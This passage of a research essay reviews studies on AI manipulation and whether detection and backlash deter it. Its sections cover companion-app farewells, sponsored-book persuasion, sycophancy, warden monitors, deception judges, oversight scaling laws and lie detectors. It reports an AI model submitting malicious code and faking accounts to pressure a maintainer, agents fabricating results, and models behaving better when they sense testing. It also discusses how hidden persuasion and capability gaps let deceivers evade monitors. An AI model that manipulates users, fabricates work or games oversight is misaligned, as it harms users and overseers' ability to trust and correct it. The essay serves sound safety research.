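Neediness and force provoked the strongest reactions. Demanding an answer made people more likely to say they would quit and criticise the app, but had no clear effect on whether they thought the company should face legal consequences. "You're leaving already?" drew a worse reaction than a neutral goodbye on only one measure, a separate question about the company's liability. "One more thing" held people's attention longest, yet they reacted no more negatively to it than to the neutral goodbye on any measure.

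Participants rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, including the two they hardly punished, so the mild reaction to those two was not simply a failure to notice. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a polite or cheerful tone hides the manipulation or softens the reaction to it. Awareness offers some protection. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

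The results show that step 3 is too strong. A user who feels manipulated can delete the app without convincing anyone else, so the manipulator can lose users who detect the manipulation or even just suspect it. The sceptic can accept this and revise the step to say that backlash requires somebody to notice. Legal action, bans and retraining still usually require evidence that persuades other people. Private irritation can sometimes lead to such evidence. One participant in the farewell experiment posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other participants described the chatbot as clingy and possessive.

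The penalties here are only what people said they would do after reading one message from an app they had never used. Someone who has confided in a companion app for a year may find it harder to leave.

### When people know and do not punish

OpenAI learned how strong such attachments can be when it tried to retire GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company had publicly withdrawn an update to this model, then ChatGPT's default, because the update flattered users too much. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August, many users protested under the label #keep4o, and some found the new model cold. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" over losing something like a friend.

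*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts from the protest over GPT-4o's removal. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% expressed practical dependence on it, such as for work users had built around it. OpenAI gave in and temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), then ended developers' access to it in February 2026.

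Users directed their anger largely at OpenAI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed a much bigger collection of posts. About 15% judged the company's handling of the controversy, about 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

It is unclear whether these users were forgiving manipulation, because OpenAI had removed the most flattering version months earlier, many users just wanted a tool that worked, and those who enjoyed the flattery may not have been misled by it. But the protest shows that users can stay loyal to a model after its faults are publicized, and that an overseer who removes a popular model may itself face a backlash. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. In the deterrence formula, this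 kind of loyalty reduces L, the system's loss if caught, because the people who might have punished the system defend it instead.

Learning the truth afterwards may also leave some of the manipulator's influence intact. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. For about half of them, on-screen labels identified the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of the others, who learned about the manipulation only at the end. After learning of it, the others still rated the advice more highly than the group that had seen the labels.

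A book-buying experiment, described in the next section, also found that people changed their minds only slightly after debriefing. If people keep acting on what a manipulator told them, the manipulator keeps part of its gain even after it is exposed, like the city adviser whose vote the council can't overturn.

### Distrust without proof

The debriefing in Smith and colleagues' experiment also affected AI systems that had done nothing wrong, since participants' opinions of AI assistants in general mostly fell in both groups. An AI system can therefore lose people's trust without being exposed itself.

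Warning people about a chatbot can reduce its influence on them without anyone having to catch it misleading people. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who were told that a chatbot intended to persuade them moved 6.7 points less on a 100-point scale than people who saw only a label saying it was an AI. About a fifth of those who were told could not correctly recall the disclosure, and the estimated effect on those who could was larger, at 8.6 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that an even simpler measure, a general warning before the conversation, also helped.

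But distrust of AI makes people less receptive to its good arguments as well as its bad ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) pooled four studies in which models argued either for or against conspiracy theories. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, by about 5 points for each standard deviation of trust. A sceptical public would therefore be harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Wardens, the monitoring models that privately warn users of suspected manipulation, could add to this problem by raising false alarms about honest systems.

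The effect of distrust on deterrence depends on whether it reduces the adviser's loss as well as its gain. If general suspicion halves the city adviser's gain of 1 but leaves its loss of 9 unchanged, the deterrence threshold falls from 10% to about 5%, which makes the overseers' job easier. But an adviser that few people trust has less trust to lose, so suspicion may reduce the loss too. If it halves both, the threshold stays at 10%.

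### Who pays

When manipulation is revealed, distrust often extends to people who had no part in it. After the Zurich disclosure, Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members of r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, human members will find it harder to persuade anyone there. The Atlantic reports that some academics worried the uproar would also damage more conventional research into how AI influences people.

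The researchers also received a warning, legal demands and threats, and they abandoned their paper. The moderators complained to the university, and Reddit sent its legal demands to the university and the research team. The language models that wrote the comments faced no penalty. It made sense to direct the backlash at people, because they had chosen the goal and designed the system, and they could be expected to respond to punishment.

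The sceptic's argument is about an AI with its own aims, which would gain from manipulation while much of the backlash fell on the company that made it. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how this could happen. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

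When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. If a model can recognise that an action would harm someone and still take it, it might also act despite recognising that it will embarrass its developer. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This leaves open the possibility Karnofsky described, that a model behaves better partly because it has become better at telling when someone is watching.

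Regulators, meanwhile, have directed their questions at companies. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. This does not show that the institute's test, or any other single incident, prompted the inquiry. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

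A fine or a fall in sales can deter a model only if it gives some weight to what happens to its developer or expects consequences for itself. L in the deterrence formula should therefore include only the losses that matter to the model. For the city adviser, the threshold rises from 10% to 25% if only a third of the loss matters to it, and to 100% if none of the loss does. A model with long-term aims might care a lot about retraining or shutdown, since either could stop it from pursuing them, while a model that cares only about finishing its current task may be indifferent to both.

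Retraining can still correct a model that was never deterred, but developers can train away only what they or their users notice and object to. Suppose a companion company rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking and penalised it for replies that made them want to quit. Judging by De Freitas and colleagues' figures, the chatbot would learn to say that it had one more thing to tell people, instead of pretending to grab them by the arm or saying that it needed them.

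## Whether people notice manipulation while it is happening

The resident talking to the city's adviser has the first chance to notice manipulation, because she reads every message it sends her and knows her own interests. But she sees only one conversation, and she doesn't know what the adviser would have told her if it had no stake in the vote. Members of r/ChangeMyView apparently never noticed the Zurich experiment's AI accounts during the four months the accounts were posting, but nobody asked members at the time whether they suspected anything.

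### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked whether people notice manipulation while it is happening. In their study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They randomly designated a fifth of the books shown to each person as sponsored, without telling most participants. Sponsorship was therefore unrelated to how well a book suited the reader, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

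About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was a search engine that listed sponsored books first. The other four were chatbots, and each person's chatbot ran on one of five leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, chosen at random. The first chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The second was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third had the same instructions, but people were warned that it would promote some products and saw the word "Sponsored" beside them. The fourth was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

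Afterwards, participants said in a survey whether the system had seemed biased or promotional. Those who said yes then named the books they thought it had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. People who reported no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
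|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no clear difference to how many people chose a sponsored book unless the chatbot tried to persuade them. When it did, the share nearly tripled, and all five models were about equally effective.

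Most people who missed the promotion suspected nothing. Only 22.3% reported any bias in the chatbot that persuaded openly, and 14.6% in the one that hid its intent. Those who did were usually right about which books were promoted, since 80% and 68% respectively of the books they named were sponsored. But the published scores imply that about 10% reported bias even in the chatbot that described every book neutrally, and they were not much better than chance at naming the sponsored books. Hidden persuasion therefore raised the share of suspicious customers only from about 10% to 15%.

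The models' tactics help explain why so few people noticed. Salvi and colleagues compared how the models described sponsored and unsponsored books, and found that the best predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the unsponsored books and perfunctory descriptions of them. The models rarely made claims that the catalogue data could disprove. A reader who gets one lukewarm sentence about a novel can't tell whether the novel deserves it without seeing how the same model describes it when it is sponsored. Anyone who can compare a few conversations can easily check this.

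Watching for manipulative language may not help people much. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people sought everyday advice from GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim in some conditions. The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the conversations. The methods' results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had shifted. Someone who relied on the same signs would probably do no better, and might be most suspicious of messages that had little effect on them.

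### The price of staying hidden

Readers chose sponsored books 20.5 percentage points less often when the chatbot hid its intent than when it persuaded openly. When hiding its intent, the chatbot tailored its praise less to the reader, added fewer caveats to unsponsored books, and almost never gave them perfunctory descriptions. These changes in tactics statistically account for 57% of the lost effect, or over 90% when combined with features of the language, such as the length of each description. Much of what made the chatbot persuasive apparently also risked making its persuasion noticeable.

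This complicates the sceptic's argument. A manipulator can avoid backlash by staying unnoticed, but it gives up some influence to do so, even if most people would never have noticed. The threat of detection can therefore reduce harm even when no manipulator is caught. However, the experiment shows only how much influence the models lost by hiding. It didn't test whether the threat of detection would make them hide, because the researchers told them to hide and nothing happened to a model that a customer caught.

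Hiding the persuasion reduced both its effect on customers' choices and its effect on the detection score by about 60%. Compared with the neutral chatbot, open persuasion won 34 more choices per hundred customers and raised the detection score by 14 points, while hidden persuasion won 14 more choices and raised the score by 6 points. Either way, the seller gained roughly 2.4 extra choices per point on the detection score, though the estimates are too rough to show that the two ratios are equal. If they are equal, and each customer who noticed cost the seller the same amount, hiding would bring no more profit than persuading fewer customers openly. Hiding makes more sense if the damage grows faster than the number of people who notice, for instance because a journalist investigates only after enough complaints.

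The deterrence formula uses the chance of exposure, which can be lower than the chance of detection. A reader who suspects the chatbot has only one conversation to show other people, and it probably contains no false statement. The city's adviser, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, has a threshold of 10%. If every reader who suspected the chatbot could expose it, the chance of exposure would be 17.9% with open persuasion, which would deter the adviser, and 9.5% with hidden persuasion, which would not. If only one in three could convince anyone else, the chances would be about 6% and 3%, and neither would deter the adviser.

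### Noticing the promotion and going along with it

The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, but 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so this smaller difference could be real or due to chance. They also tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, on newly recruited people, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

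Salvi and colleagues suggest that people treated the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with what the chatbot was telling them. The models also occasionally undermined the label by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. But some readers may have understood that the chatbot was selling them a book and wanted it anyway. If they would have made the same choice after more thought, it wasn't a result of manipulation, and the 55.5% overstates how often the labels failed.

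Revealing the promotion afterwards had little more effect. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored and why. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, including the one with labels. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with the search engine. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by the choices they had been persuaded to make.

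The 5-point drop looks small partly because few people had wanted the book. Only 30% to 39% kept it the first time, so the drop amounts to about one in seven of those who had kept theirs. They also couldn't exchange it for another title, so anyone who resented the chatbot could only take a dollar instead. Even so, most people who learned that the chatbot had steered them stayed with the result.

More informative warnings may work better. The on-screen labels in Smith and colleagues' experiment, which reduced the chatbot's influence on beliefs by 78%, named each tactic, highlighted the words that used it and explained what hidden aim it might serve. In interviews about an early version, one person described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and found that the labels made this more apparent. From the word "Sponsored", people learn that someone has paid,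 but not how the chatbot is trying to influence them. However, one experiment measured changes in belief and the other measured which book people chose, so the labels may not explain all of the difference in results. People would also need a second model to write such explanations during a conversation.

### Advertisements inside answers

An earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), tested whether people recognise advertising when they are using a chatbot for something else. In the study, 179 people spent about half an hour using a chatbot that looked much like ChatGPT for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. They believed that the researchers were studying the chatbot's personality. It ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. For some people, it worked relevant products into its answers, and for others it also added a small "Sponsored" link below them.

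Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of the people who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers. Fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant saw the online course providers Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook advertising links for references, which made the answers seem more credible. Of the 58 people whose chatbot displayed the "Sponsored" link, 29 did not notice it and four clicked on it.

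People mostly became critical once the survey started asking about advertising. Some then said they felt angry or tricked. A few had become suspicious earlier, and about 18 had asked the chatbot about the advertisements. Asking the chatbot is an unreliable way to check, because it is also the manipulator. One person complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

Some experienced users spotted the advertising at once because most chatbots they knew did not advertise. That clue would disappear if every chatbot advertised. Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, who co-wrote the study, wrote in Inside Retail that OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT but had said it would not let them alter the chatbot's replies. Users could not easily check such a promise from their own conversations.

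### Why satisfied users do not look for steering

In both of these studies, people had asked for help and received it. A writing assistant is even less likely to arouse suspicion, since it seems only to finish the user's sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some of them received suggestions from a model the researchers had biased towards one side. If someone typed "In my view", the model might complete the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty.

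People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale, even if they had accepted none of them. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not protect people, perhaps because a one-sided argument can be free of errors. The effect may also fade. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), which reports a similar experiment, describes the shift it found as probably temporary.

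Flattery gives people a reason not to look for manipulation. AI researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them excessively "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

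People who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and they were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Participants often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a related experiment, where people imagined themselves in a quarrel, those who thought the adviser more objective were also more swayed by its flattery. If agreement makes an adviser look impartial, people are least likely to check its advice when it tells them what they want to hear.

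In that experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that the advice came from a person and others that the same advice came from an AI. People trusted the AI less, but its flattery affected them just as much. But the experiments had no neutral adviser for comparison, so some of the difference between endorsement and disapproval may come from people being influenced by criticism rather than by flattery.

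People can recognise flattery when someone asks them to judge it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's ratings of sycophancy were more than two standard deviations higher for chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic than for less flattering ones. But people may not recognise flattery while they are busy with something else. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had 24 students repair faulty machine-learning programs, once with an ordinary chatbot and once with a sycophantic one. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, and the 5% could easily have been chance. Most of the students could not tell that the sycophantic chatbot was excessively agreeable, although they had used both.

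Users may even penalise the more honest system. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with versions told to flatter users or to put accuracy first, in two experiments with about 200 people each. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most flattering one 9%. Yet people rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. This loss of approval, like false alarms, raises the detection rate that overseers need.

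Naveed and Fain also found that people did not rate the flattering versions above the ordinary assistant, which was already fairly sycophantic. The version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions on policy. A system could therefore please its users without influencing their opinions, but the danger is that satisfied users have no reason to find out whether it is influencing them.

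### Higher stakes, longer use and fair warning

Salvi and colleagues' participants had little at stake, since they were choosing a free e-book and two thirds of them preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. People might examine advice more carefully when they are buying a house or deciding who controls a city's budget. They might also find that advice harder to evaluate than a book recommendation, because readers can judge whether a novel sounds appealing but few residents can audit a budget.

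The book experiment took about 11 minutes, which gave people little time to see a pattern. If regular customers had an independent 9.5% chance of noticing hidden persuasion in each session, about half would notice it within seven sessions. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. Someone who misses the bias once may keep missing it for the same reasons, and may trust the chatbot more each time a recommendation turns out well.

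Most participants also had no warning that a chatbot might steer them, and Salvi and colleagues expect detection to improve as the public learns that this happens. However, their survey asked directly about bias, so some people may have begun to suspect it only when they read the question, which ordinary users don't see. The chatbot in *Ads that Talk Back* was also unusually easy to catch, because it promoted a product in every answer where one was even remotely relevant.

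In the book, advertising and writing experiments, the researchers decided what the model should promote and had it do so to everyone in the group. A system with its own aims could choose whom to manipulate. The city's adviser might give a suspicious resident a complete and balanced answer but give her trusting neighbour only selected facts. It would win fewer votes that way, but the people best able to catch it would see no manipulation.

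## Whether a weaker overseer can catch a more capable manipulator

A resident who misses the slant in the city adviser's answers could rely on someone better placed to notice it, such as an auditor with a monitoring model. But the adviser may also be more capable than the auditor.

An adviser more capable than its auditor could defeat the audit in several ways. If the auditor asks why it left out the neighbouring towns, it could give a reason that an honest adviser might also have had. It could choose which true statements to make from a larger set of facts than the auditor knows. It could also reach conclusions that the auditor can't check. If it forecasts that the city can safely put off a bridge repair for three years, and nobody at the council can follow the forecast, the council can't tell whether it is good advice, an honest mistake or manipulation.

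On the other hand, catching a manipulator may take less ability than manipulating, because checking an answer is often easier than inventing it. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. AI researchers have tried to exploit this with a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks a winner. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theory that a judge who can make only fairly quick checks can settle much harder questions if both sides argue as well as possible. It also mentions a 2024 study in which weak language models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap between them became too large.

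An overseer may also know things the manipulator doesn't. For example, an auditor posing as a resident knows the conversation is a test, which the adviser may not know.

Finally, the overseer can use AI. With a good monitoring model, the overseer's own ability matters much less than how the adviser compares with the best detector the overseer has reason to trust. The most capable detector available might be another copy of the adviser, with the same tendency to push for approval. An overseer who can't rule that out may have to use an older or smaller model, so the gap between adviser and detector can be wide even when equally capable AI exists.

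### A second model that reads the conversation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weaker model could protect people from a stronger one. The weaker model, called the warden, reads the conversation but not the stronger model's private reasoning. After each message, it either stays silent or sends the user a short private note. It can't block or change anything.

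In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose which of two candidates to hire, which folders to open to a coding assistant, whether to pitch a bold or a safe plan to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of these decisions, picked at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund that paid the broker a high fee. The AI was Gemini 3 Flash. Only some participants had a warden, which was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

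The AI with a hidden goal got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced its success by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the board pitch. The reduction in hiring was 19 points and could have been due to chance.

Wachowiak and colleagues then replaced the people with language models to compare wardens across 14 scenarios and seven model families. In each family, the most capable model played the manipulator and the least capable played the target. The manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one, 12.8% with a mid-sized one, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. The difference between the weakest and strongest wardens is statistically clear, but small compared with the difference between a weak warden and none.

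The weak warden was the same model as the target, but because it had a different job, it prevented about three fifths of the successful manipulation. This suggests that many targets could have recognised the manipulation but were occupied with the decision, as people using a helpful chatbot often are. Telling the targets to watch for manipulation, without giving them a warden, also protected them fairly well, although several wardens did better. The simulated targets followed warnings much more closely than people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect a person.

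The manipulator was not trying to fool the warden. It was instructed to persuade the other party, its instructions did not mention a warden, and it never saw the warden's notes. It therefore had no reason to avoid the tactics the warden was instructed to look for, such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure. During one board pitch, for instance, the warden warned that the manipulator was using "guilt and peer pressure" to push the bold plan.

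The city's adviser does nothing that obvious. The warden helped least with hiring, the task most like the adviser's, because honest and biased consultants both discuss the candidates' strengths and weaknesses. Participants could also check a warning against the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds, which they had in front of them. But a resident warned about the waiting-list figures would have to find the figures for other towns.

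A warden of this kind prevents manipulation, but only the user sees its warnings, so a manipulator whose attempt fails suffers no penalty. This makes L zero in the deterrence formula, so a manipulator that succeeds 30% of the time still gains by trying. To deter manipulation, the warnings would have to reach someone who could penalize the manipulator, and mistaken warnings would then do more damage.

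### What false alarms cost

The wardens made mistakes when the AI was honest. People with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one, and for simulated targets the drop was 14.8 points. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates for steering. In the investment task, it reinforced some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated the honest broker's focus on the best average return as possible manipulation.

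Some false alarms did little harm. When the warden objected to an honest coding assistant's request for a folder, people usually offered the assistant something narrower, such as a single file, and the work could continue. In the board pitch, people with a warden made the better choice more often even when the AI was honest.

Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. In the human experiment, it prevented 35 manipulated decisions per hundred manipulative conversations and spoiled about nine good decisions per hundred honest ones. If both kinds of bad decision are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least 20% of conversations are manipulative. In the simulations, that threshold is 40%. Most people presumably meet manipulation less often than that, so a warden like this makes most sense where a manipulated decision would be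 much worse than needless caution, as it might be in a vote on who controls the budget.

False alarms also weaken deterrence if overseers punish an adviser whenever a warden objects. In the simulations, the wardens sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulators as about honest AIs. If overseers punished honest advisers half as often as manipulative ones, then with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, they would have to catch about 18% of manipulation to deter it, compared with 10% if they never punished honest advisers.

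### When larger models fooled the judges

The warden's ability made little difference in those simulations, but the deceiver's ability made a large difference in an experiment reported in *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents tasks in fields such as medicine, law and finance. When the agents couldn't finish a task, they sometimes invented results, for instance by creating a fake file. Judge models read the record of each task and decided whether the agent had been deceptive. The agents and judges came from the same family of models and ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size.

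The judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents, but only 62% to 71% of the time about the largest. Guessing would have been right half the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger agents' more convincing files and more coherent false explanations.

The capability gap between agent and judge can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 is much more capable than any of these agents, but as a judge it was right 71% of the time about the smallest agent and 63% about the largest. Any judge, however capable, can be wrong about a plausible account if it considers only plausibility.

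Zhou and colleagues' own method, FormalJudge, makes the judge rely less on plausibility. The judge model breaks the task into small factual questions and answers them from the record, and a logic program then checks whether the answers satisfy the user's requirements. Suppose a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The program finds that the trip is within budget but the hotel starts a day early, whatever the agent writes in its report. With this method, even the smallest judge was right about the largest agents more than 90% of the time.

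This is good evidence that checking can be easier than inventing, but it has two weaknesses. Three leading models decided by majority vote which records were deceptive, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with those models. A fabrication that fooled most of them would count as honest. The method also needs a clear requirement to check, such as the start date a user gives for a hotel booking. It is much harder to specify how much a parent should hear about other towns' waiting lists.

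The researchers also found that simple omissions were harder to detect than elaborate deceptions, because fabricated evidence leaves more traces. This somewhat weakens the worry about better cover stories, since an overseer could check each added detail. It also suggests that the city's adviser would be harder to catch, because it leaves things out.

### How the odds change with the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how an overseer's chances fall as the capability gap grows. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They then had models play four games, as either a deceiver or an overseer, and estimated how skill in each role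 increased with general ability.

A gap in general ability matters only if it creates a gap in the relevant skill. Suppose an overseer catches an equally capable manipulator half the time, and the manipulator then gains 400 Elo points of general ability. If each point adds one point of skill at deception, the overseer now catches it 9% of the time. If each adds half a point, the overseer catches it 24% of the time, and if none of the extra ability helps with deception, the rate stays at 50%. Skill can also reach a ceiling, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw even if one is much more intelligent.

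| Game | The overseer's task | How skill changed with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer through group discussion | Rose faster for overseers than for deceivers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rose for judges, flat for debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Rose faster for deceivers | 10.0% |
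| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Rose for overseers, mostly flat for the AI | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, and the others are low. The figures are also fairly optimistic in one respect, because Engels and colleagues assume that overseers can work in a chain, starting with a trusted model, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. They then choose the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. The estimates are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results of models playing games.

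More ability still helped overseers more than deceivers in three of the four games. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, stronger deceivers mainly got better at writing malicious functions that worked. Among the functions that worked, those written by more capable models were no more likely to get past the overseer.

Low success rates are also less of a problem for deterrence than for containment. Catching an AI 13.5% of the time would be disastrous if the AI needed to escape only once. But the city's adviser, which gains 1 if its manipulation goes undetected and loses 9 if it is exposed, does better by being honest when the chance of exposure is above 10%. The estimates for Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames are all close to that threshold. Winning one of these games is not the same as exposing a manipulator, and the comparison ignores false alarms, but a large enough backlash could deter a manipulator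 that overseers usually miss.

Later experiments have tested much wider gaps in size between overseer and manipulator. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate over a used car. The seller had instructions to hide a failing transmission. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's messages and private reasoning, and warned the buyer when the two conflicted. Against a seller with 235 billion parameters, a mid-sized buyer walked away from 41% of negotiations when it had the monitor, compared with 8% when it did not.

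The monitor could succeed against a model more than a hundred times its size because it saw the seller's reasoning. One seller, for instance, noted in its reasoning that a shudder was "temporarily masked", but its message described a car with no mechanical problems. Noticing this contradiction takes little skill, but an outside overseer may never see the reasoning, and the reasoning may not always reveal the deception so clearly.

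Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the monitor's alerts and judged 50 of them correct. This probably overstates the monitor's accuracy, because every seller was told to hide the defect. If most sellers were honest, a larger share of the alerts would be false. The researchers did not measure how much deception the monitor missed. It flagged the largest sellers less often than the smallest, which could mean that the largest lied less or that the monitor couldn't follow them.

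Warnings also had limited value to a buyer that couldn't use them. Even with warnings, the smallest buyer accepted a deal from the largest seller more than half the time. Telling the seller about the monitor didn't reduce its flagged deceptions, which rose from 103 to 109 per hundred negotiations, although fewer negotiations ended in a sale. This is roughly what the deterrence formula predicts, since the seller was following instructions and faced no penalty beyond losing the sale.

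A weak monitor may do better if it keeps learning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained agents with monitors that had to support their accusations with evidence from the record. Agents eventually found ways past fixed monitors. But a weaker monitor that kept learning limited a stronger agent's deception about as well as a monitor that matched the agent's ability, although it usually needed more training.

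### Detecting lies from inside a model

An overseer with access to a model's internal activity might catch a lie that looks honest in the model's written output. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors. They defined a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false.

One detector was another language model that read the subject's written reasoning and answers. A second asked the subject 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and used its probabilities of answering yes to judge whether it had lied. The other two were probes, small classifiers that learn to recognise lying from a model's internal activity. One used the activity during the suspected lie, and the other used the activity as the subject answered the question "did you lie?"

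Cooney and colleagues first prompted models to lie in answer to trivia questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. They tested 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, contrary to what the sceptic would expect. The researchers suggest that more capable models may have clearer internal representations of whether they are being honest, which would make their lies easier to detect.

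They then trained 13 models to hide something. One treated the user as a woman, using feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table shows how three of the detectors did. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
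|---|---|---|
| Probe during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe during the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that read the subjects' reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers kept only examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They needed proof that the models were lying, but this selection favoured a detector that reads reasoning.

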